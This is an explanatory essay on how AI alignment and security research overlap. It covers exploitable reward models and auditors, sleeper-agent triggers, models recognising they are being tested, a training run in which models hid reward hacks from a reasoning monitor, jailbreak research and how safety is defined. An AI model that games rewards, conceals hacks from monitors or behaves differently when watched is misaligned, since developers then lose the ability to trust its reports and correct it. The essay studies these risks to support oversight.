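Most plans for aligning a powerful model rely on helper models to train or check it, such as a reward model or a program that looks for signs of deception. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) argues that if these helpers have exploitable weaknesses, as every machine learning system has had so far, the main model may end up satisfying the helpers without doing what people want.

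FAR.AI estimated the risk by rating how capable the main model would be of exploiting its helper and how strongly training would push it to do so. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements.

| How developers train or check the model | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores | Medium | High | High |
| Copying examples of good behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
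| Testing or inspecting the model with an auditing tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Training a model to copy people is safer because nothing rewards it for finding mistakes, but the model can't get much better than the people it copies. Auditing also looks safe because the auditor's verdict plays no part in training. In practice, the verdict still has some influence on the model, because a developer who sees a bad result will usually change something and try again.

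Suppose nine out of ten training runs produce a flawed model, and an audit catches 90% of flawed models and passes every sound one. Out of 100 runs, ten sound models and nine flawed ones will pass on average. A developer who keeps training new models until one passes therefore has about a 47% chance of releasing a flawed one, even though no model has tried to deceive the audit.

FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would make AI systems robust before AI transforms society, 45% that they would do so afterwards, and 35% that they never would. It counted systems as "robust" if nobody could practically exploit them to cause a catastrophe. The organisation therefore preferred to look for alignment methods that still work when the helper models are fallible. Its percentages are guesses, but its argument does not depend on the model being clever or hostile. FAR.AI notes that the "adversary"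 may be just the ordinary program that adjusts a model's weights.

### Would an attacker have found it first?

If training can act like an attacker, a security test might also rule out accidents. Carlini made this argument to alignment researchers in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. If an adversary who is trying to make something happen cannot succeed, he said, "randomness alone is also not going to make it work". He gave the example of a model discovering how to deceive its user, which shouldn't happen by chance if someone maliciously trying to bring it about fails.

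A competent attacker who fails to make a model do something harmful has shown that harm is unlikely in the situations he could search. An accident in one of those situations is therefore unlikely, provided the model is no more likely to do harm in use than it was in the test. Carlini's argument also contrasts an attacker with chance, but reinforcement learning is itself a search, and may try far more possibilities than any human tester.

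Even a tester who can type anything will struggle to cover every situation. Alignment researchers sometimes imagine a model that behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of a huge published number that nobody has factored. The model could check the factors with a single multiplication, but no tester could supply them. That example is artificial, but the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues trained had triggers as simple as a date. Ordinary tests also leave out more mundane situations. A jailbreak contest in a chat window would not have shown what Mythos 5 does when it has a hard task, a live internet connection and no one trying to mislead it. Such a contest could also miss emergent misalignment, because a model with that problem can still refuse harmful requests.

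### Models that can tell they are being tested

The other condition, that a model behaves the same in testing as in use, is also in doubt. A model with test awareness picks up on signs that it is being evaluated, and it might behave differently when those signs are absent. An attacker's failure in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use. Researchers had no reason to worry about this with most image classifiers, because their output depended only on the picture, and a test picture looked like any other.

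The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. These signs of test awareness make good results harder to interpret, but they do not show that the results were wrong, because a model that recognises a test need not behave any better as a result. The Mythos 5 incident led to the same problem. According to XenoSpectrum, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of being evaluated.

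Training can also hide bad behaviour from a monitor without the model being aware of it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by accident, to this reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

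If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46. A developer who judged progress by what the model wrote would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made it mention them less often.

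FAR.AI's argument predicts this result. A monitor that only reads the reasoning gives the model little incentive to evade it, but once training penalises the reasoning, leaving out the incriminating words raises the model's score. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any released model, so the percentages may not apply to other models.

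### How confident can a developer be?

Developers now have to make an overall judgement from this kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that the company is unaware of. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low. Its stated limitations include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that context-specific misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Carlini's argument depends on these two conditions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the company had raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low".

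METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the "low" rating was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

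That is an uncomfortable basis for a low rating, because capability is the part that changes fastest. The review is also limited, because it is relatively lightweight by its own description and relies entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions.

Security teams have long planned for insiders as well as outsiders, and some researchers now treat an AI model as a possible insider threat. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applied a similar idea when it assessed the risk from misaligned agents working inside four AI companies.

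### The argument over the security mindset

There is an older dispute about whether alignment researchers should think like security experts at all. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, published two dialogues about the "security mindset", a term he took from the security expert Bruce Schneier. He contrasted it with ordinary paranoia, which means thinking of attacks and blocking each one. For example, an ordinarily paranoid programmer encrypts the file of users' passwords, while one with the security mindset designs the system never to store the passwords, so there are none to steal. The aim is to depend on as few assumptions as possible, because any of them might be false.

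Yudkowsky thinks alignment needs this habit because a powerful system searching for ways to reach its goal will put the same strain on hidden assumptions as an attacker would. He also thinks a developer whose AI is looking for ways around the safeguards has already made a mistake, so he doesn't recommend building a hostile system and guarding it well.

In a 2023 reply to an interview with Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope objected that most fields do not work like computer security, and that machine learning is a particularly poor match. Alignment, he argued, usually has no equivalent of the intelligent enemy who searches a secure system for every flaw. A misaligned AI could become such an enemy, but assuming that it will means assuming that alignment has already failed. Pope also pointed out that neural networks tolerate a lot of interference. Researchers can often delete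 parts of a network at random during training and end up with a better one, whereas deleting random lines from a security program would be disastrous.

Gao and colleagues' results count against part of Pope's objection. In their experiments, a program that simply selected for high scores exposed the proxies' mistakes without any intelligent adversary. In Google's run, a misplaced penalty was enough to make a model's reasoning less honest about its hacks. So a flaw in a reward or a monitor can matter even if no person or machine is deliberately looking for it.

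But in the same experiments, optimising against an imperfect proxy improved the answers before it made them worse, so a developer who stopped in time would have had a better model. That result doesn't support treating every flaw as fatal. An attack gives the developer no such early benefit. The security mindset therefore seems most useful where training optimises hard against a learned score, and least useful where a model mostly copies examples. Developers have been relying more on reinforcement learning as they train agents for long tasks, which strengthens Yudkowsky's side of the argument.

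Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether developers will have the chance to learn from their mistakes. Pope expects them to find and fix problems in weaker systems before the stakes become extreme. Yudkowsky expects the methods to fail when a system becomes powerful enough for one failure to be final. The incidents of 2026 give Pope some support, since they did limited damage, came to light and led Anthropic to change its practices. But they came to light partly because the models left plain records of what they had done, and a more capable model trained under a penalty like Google's might not leave such records.

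## How do the security and alignment communities define harm?

Security and alignment researchers disagree about how to look for failures, as in the argument over the security mindset, and also about what counts as one. Suppose someone jailbreaks a chatbot and gets bomb-making advice that is already on the internet. The model failed to refuse as its developer trained it to, but it is much less clear whether anyone is worse off.

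Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, use this case to explain why the two groups misunderstand each other. They treat alignment as part of safety and use the term to mean making a model follow human values and intentions in general, which covers more than refusal training. They compare safety and security on four points.

| | Safety | Security |
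|---|---|---|
| What to protect | People and things around the system | The system itself, including its data and safeguards |
| From what | Mostly accidents and design faults | People who attack it on purpose |
| How to frame the problem | Estimate how often failures happen and make them rarer | Find the worst that an attacker can do |
| How to govern it (in aviation, for example) | Standards for building and flying aircraft | Passenger screening and locked cockpit doors |

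### One answer, judged four ways

Safety researchers look first at who might be hurt, while security researchers look first at whether a safeguard failed. Critics of jailbreak research often say that a jailbroken model's advice on bombs is naive and impractical, so the jailbreak adds little danger. A security researcher would still call it a failure, whatever the answer contained, because a user got past a safeguard the developer built to prevent that kind of answer.

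The two groups also worry about different users. Refusal training makes a chatbot less likely to give dangerous advice to people who ask plainly or stumble into the subject. Qi and colleagues count that as a real success, and they object when people dismiss the training because attackers can get past it.

A rare failure also looks much worse to the security community than to the alignment community. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains an odd phrase that makes the model give harmful advice, most users will seldom see the failure, but an attacker who knows the phrase will succeed every time. Refusal training lowers the average loss on a fixed collection of harmful requests, but an attacker can look for a request unlike any of them.

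Responsibility is the least settled point. In the United States, a company that released the chatbot without safeguards could be liable if someone used its advice to hurt people. If the company had followed best practice and the user had jailbroken the model, a court might decide that the user's action broke the causal link between the company and the injury. The company could also argue that the industry has no agreed best practice against jailbreaks. So a company may have a legal reason to call a harmful answer a security failure, even though security researchers are the ones who blame its safeguard.

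### Does a broken safeguard matter if nobody is hurt?

Qi and colleagues defend the security view by arguing that more capable models will be able to do more damage, so it makes sense to study how safeguards break while the answers are still fairly harmless. This is a good reason to study refusal training, which developers still use, but a weaker reason to worry about the best-protected models, because their developers have since added separate filters for the most dangerous subjects. A jailbreak that works for commonplace bomb-making advice may not get past those filters.

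A chatbot may add danger even when every fact it gives is public, because it can answer follow-up questions and correct a reader's mistakes, which a web page can't. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks therefore accounts for what an attacker gains over existing tools and weaker models.

Both views appeared in the dispute over Claude Fable 5. The US government acted because a safeguard had been broken, and Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws. Willison thought it "absurd" to treat a request to fix code as a jailbreak.

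Some people in alignment care about the bomb-making advice as evidence about the model, even if nobody could use it. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* treats such answers as evidence of inner misalignment, which means that training has given a model a different aim from the intended one. On this view, a model that refuses only in familiar languages or file formats has learned something narrower than its developers wanted, because a person who understood why not to help with a weapon would refuse in any of them.

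The evidence supports the first half of that argument better than the second. Refusal training clearly fails to generalise, but in experiments on models' activations, some jailbreaks stopped the model from refusing without changing its internal signal of harm. The model may recognise that a request is harmful and still not refuse, and that alone does not show what aim it has, if any.

### Alignment as a requirement

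In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) criticises both communities from the standpoint of system safety. This branch of engineering studies how whole systems, such as aircraft, come to harm people.

Khlaaf argues that alignment is a system requirement: it describes what a system should do to satisfy the people who want it. Safety is about harm to others, which can happen even when the system does exactly what those people want. In her example, a self-driving car is required to get into the correct lane before a turn. A car could do this every time and still cause crashes, so a separate safety requirement says it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve by more than 2 metres per second squared.

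On this view, refusing to give bomb-making advice is also a requirement. Breaking it does not necessarily hurt anyone, and a chatbot that meets it can still be unsafe. For instance, a chatbot that is encouraging, as its developer wanted, might encourage a patient to stop taking a necessary medicine.

Khlaaf also thinks threat modelling is the wrong tool for measuring such harms, because its purpose is to protect a system from its surroundings. Scoring schemes such as CVSS rate individual vulnerabilities and do not cover harm that the design itself might do to people. She similarly objects to how AI developers use the term "red teaming". In computer security, it means staging an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use it for probing a model until it produces something harmful, which she would call stress testing.

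In her alternative, assessors first describe where a system will operate and who will use it. They then list the hazards and rate each one by multiplying its probability by its severity. The same bomb-making advice could get a high rating in a chemistry tutor for teenagers and a low one in a tool for licensed demolition engineers. She points out that aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

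This is a sensible way to assess a product with a definite use, but developers sell chatbots for almost everything. Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each use and admits that nobody knows how to determine the probabilities for AI systems. Attackers make this even harder because they keep changing their methods, so past failures are a poor guide to future attacks, as Qi and colleagues point out. Khlaaf leaves room for threat modelling within the larger assessment, which treats an attack as one hazard among others, and a worst-case search probably belongs there.

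### Can intent separate safety from security?

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose a simpler division, in which safety deals with unintended harm and security deals with deliberate attacks.

A message from Alice to Bob illustrates the difference between accidents and attacks. To guard against noise on the line, Alice adds a checksum, a number calculated from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation to see whether the numbers match. This doesn't stop an attacker, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum for it. To guard against attackers, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. The example makes a good case for treating accidents and attacks as separate problems, since protection that works against accidents can be worthless against an opponent.

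For chatbots, Lin and colleagues count harmful instructions from a misaligned model as a safety problem and jailbreaks as a security problem. But three people could get the same bomb-making advice in different ways. The first wants to build a bomb and simply asks. The second is curious and tries twenty rewordings for fun until one works. The third is a novelist whose story happens to resemble a role-play jailbreak. Only the first intends harm and only the second uses tricks on purpose, but the developer sees nothing except what they typed.

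Qi and colleagues acknowledge this grey area. They mention people who give a system adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed in public in 2016.

When choosing a defence, whether someone is searching for failures matters more than why. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, a curious user who tries twenty rewordings has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, so that user is harder to stop than a would-be bomber who asks once. Training can also search for failures without any intent, as reward hacking shows. Intent still matters afterwards, for example when the company decides whether to ban the user or call the police.

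Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, avoid some of these difficulties by asking whether an attacker has interfered with any step between the training data and the answer. If not, they class the problem as safety. They judge the answer by the same rule in both cases:

φ = φ₁ and φ₂,

where φ₁ is true if the answer is helpful and φ₂ is true if it is harmless. A system should satisfy φ both when nobody attacks it and when an attacker with stated abilities does.

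This at least lets researchers use one definition of harm for both accidents and attacks. Somebody must still write φ and decide whether an odd prompt counts as interference. Villa and colleagues accept that φ depends on the designer's objectives, so a model trained to say that elephants can fly meets its objectives when it says so. Khlaaf objects to this kind of standard because it measures a system against what its makers wanted.

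### Separate funding and changing names

Funders have separated safety from security in practice. Qi and colleagues report that the US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme excludes "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded such research through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception programme. A team studying how a car handles a snow-covered road sign could apply to the first programme, but a team studying a sign that someone altered to fool the car would need the second.

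Treating safety and security as separate subjects can lead people to overlook one of them. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration had to tell medical device makers to consider cybersecurity, although it already had rules for managing safety risks. When Qi and colleagues searched Meta's report on its Llama 2 models, they found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, and none of those five uses concerned attacks on the models.

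The distinction between safety and security can also get lost in translation, because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both. This mattered in nuclear diplomacy, where American officials found it easier to share safety technology than security technology, which might have revealed weaknesses in their own defences.

Governments have also changed their terms. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that "AI security" can mean either the protection of AI systems from cyberattacks or the effects of advanced AI on national security. The British name is closer to the second meaning. The UK institute still tests what models might do to the outside world,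 which Qi and colleagues would call safety.

### Do the groups work together?

Several recent studies have counted papers to see how these fields relate, but none directly measures how often security and alignment researchers cite or work with each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, come closest. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords followed by a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or on AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

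That figure is about safety and ethics, however. The study counted "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" as safety keywords and left out the main security conferences, so it groups jailbreak specialists with alignment researchers. Even the gap between safety and ethics may be smaller than 83.1% suggests, because just over half of these authors had written about both, judging by the keywords. Roytburg and Miller could also connect 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field through a chain of up to five collaborations, compared with 23.6% of pairs within safety and 15.0% within ethics.

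*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 safety papers, mostly peer-reviewed, found by November 2023. It mapped which words appeared together in their titles and abstracts. Adversarial attacks and defences formed a separate cluster from safe reinforcement learning, classification, and the effects of AI on people. This suggests that adversarial research was part of the safety literature but had its own vocabulary. However, the search was likely to include adversarial research because "robust" was one of the search terms. The review also left out the online forums where many alignment researchers discuss their work.

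Safety research has since focused much more on security topics. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Among the safety papers, the share on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%.

Silva and Oduro are concerned with the harms that both groups leave out. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. They argue that a field focused on catastrophes overlooks harms that Black people already suffer. They note that most AI companies' safety frameworks have no threshold for discrimination that would force the company to act, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover it. Some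 of the papers may discuss these harms outside their abstracts, but the gap between 11% and 78% is probably too large for that to explain it.

Alignment research may have adopted security's topics more than its habit of looking for the worst case. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers. All four on red teaming or robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none of the six on interpretability or training from human feedback did. None of the ten cited an independent check of its main claim. One person coded the papers, and a sample of ten can offer no more than a hint.

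Safety research also appears at security conferences. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examined 72 papers on language models from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 and listed 14 of them under "Generative AI Safety".

Some researchers belong to both communities. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016 and "Jailbroken" in 2023. In between, he worked with Nicholas Carlini and others on "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", which treats many security problems as part of safety. Edoardo Debenedetti helped build AgentDojo and CaMeL, and co-wrote the comparison by Qi and colleagues. Even Lin and colleagues, who want to separate the fields, had support from both the National Science Foundation and a "safety science" award.

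### What researchers get rewarded for

Security conferences seem to favour research on attacks over research on defences. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted the attack and defence papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy. Those from security conferences included 189 on attacks and 90 on defences. Those from AI conferences were nearly balanced, with 332 on attacks and 297 on defences, although the main computer vision conferences leaned more heavily towards attacks than the security conferences.

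Zhang's explanation is that an attack only has to work once, on one version of one model, while reviewers expect a defence to hold against many kinds of attack without making the model less useful. Companies also keep many defences secret. The exact ratios of attack papers to defence papers depend heavily on which surveys are chosen, since one survey of black-box attacks cited 34 attack papers for every defence paper.

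Rando (2025), in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, complains that jailbreak research has become a contest for slightly higher attack success rates, like the competition on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. A typical paper invents another fictional scenario and reports that it works 5% more often. Few people seem to need these improvements, since researchers still test defences with the original GCG attack.

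Rando contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, a kind of memory error that lets an attacker take over a program. After a famous early paper explained how to exploit them, the influential work that followed introduced defences or fundamentally different attacks. He would still welcome a jailbreak that beats a system its developers call robust, or one that reveals a new kind of weakness. By that standard, an attack that produces useless advice about bombs could be more worth publishing than one that uses a familiar trick to produce dangerous advice.

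One reply included in a later version of the essay was that researchers are poor judges of their own papers' importance, so reviewers should help decide. Another was that incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agreed with both, but would rather send newcomers to more promising problems. Others said models were becoming more robust. He attributed most of that progress to closed commercial systems with many parts, which protect users but make it harder for outsiders to tell whether anyone has fixed the underlying weakness.

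The pull towards small gains extends beyond jailbreak research. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) found that incentives throughout AI research encourage people to pursue marginal improvements in summary scores.

In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) responds to a professor whose defences he had broken and who said he does not care about improving security. Carlini says he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys puzzles, but decides when to publish by asking who would be hurt. If the owner can fix a flaw, he usually waits before publishing. For example, he warned the owners of image datasets before publishing a poisoning attack that used expired web addresses.

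Carlini sees no reason to delay publishing a flaw that nobody can fix. Glaze, one of the professor's defences, adds faint noise to artists' pictures to make them less useful for training AI. Artists cannot change copies that other people have already downloaded, so each day of delay would lead more artists to rely on protection that does not work. Carlini may study a broken defence as a puzzle, but when he decides whether to publish, he considers harm to people outside the system, as a safety researcher would.

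### Which disagreements are only about words?

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes counting any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as safety research, but acknowledges that researchers do not use the term that way. If they did, they could stop arguing about whether a jailbreak is a safety problem or a security problem, and the institutes' new names would cause less confusion.

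Two teams that agree on what every word means could still disagree about which faults to fix first, because they are trying to protect different things. Suppose a hospital's chatbot has two faults and its developer has time to fix only one this month. One is a jailbreak that gets publicly available bomb-making advice out of the chatbot every time. The other is that, with no attacker involved, the chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose in one answer out of 100,000. A team that ranks faults by how badly a safeguard has failed would fix the jailbreak. Khlaaf's method would probably put the dosing error first, because it is a more likely hazard in a hospital than a bomb.

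The developer could settle part of that dispute by testing whether the same jailbreak also gets the model to give advice that could help someone poison patients. If it does, both teams would have a reason to fix the jailbreak first.
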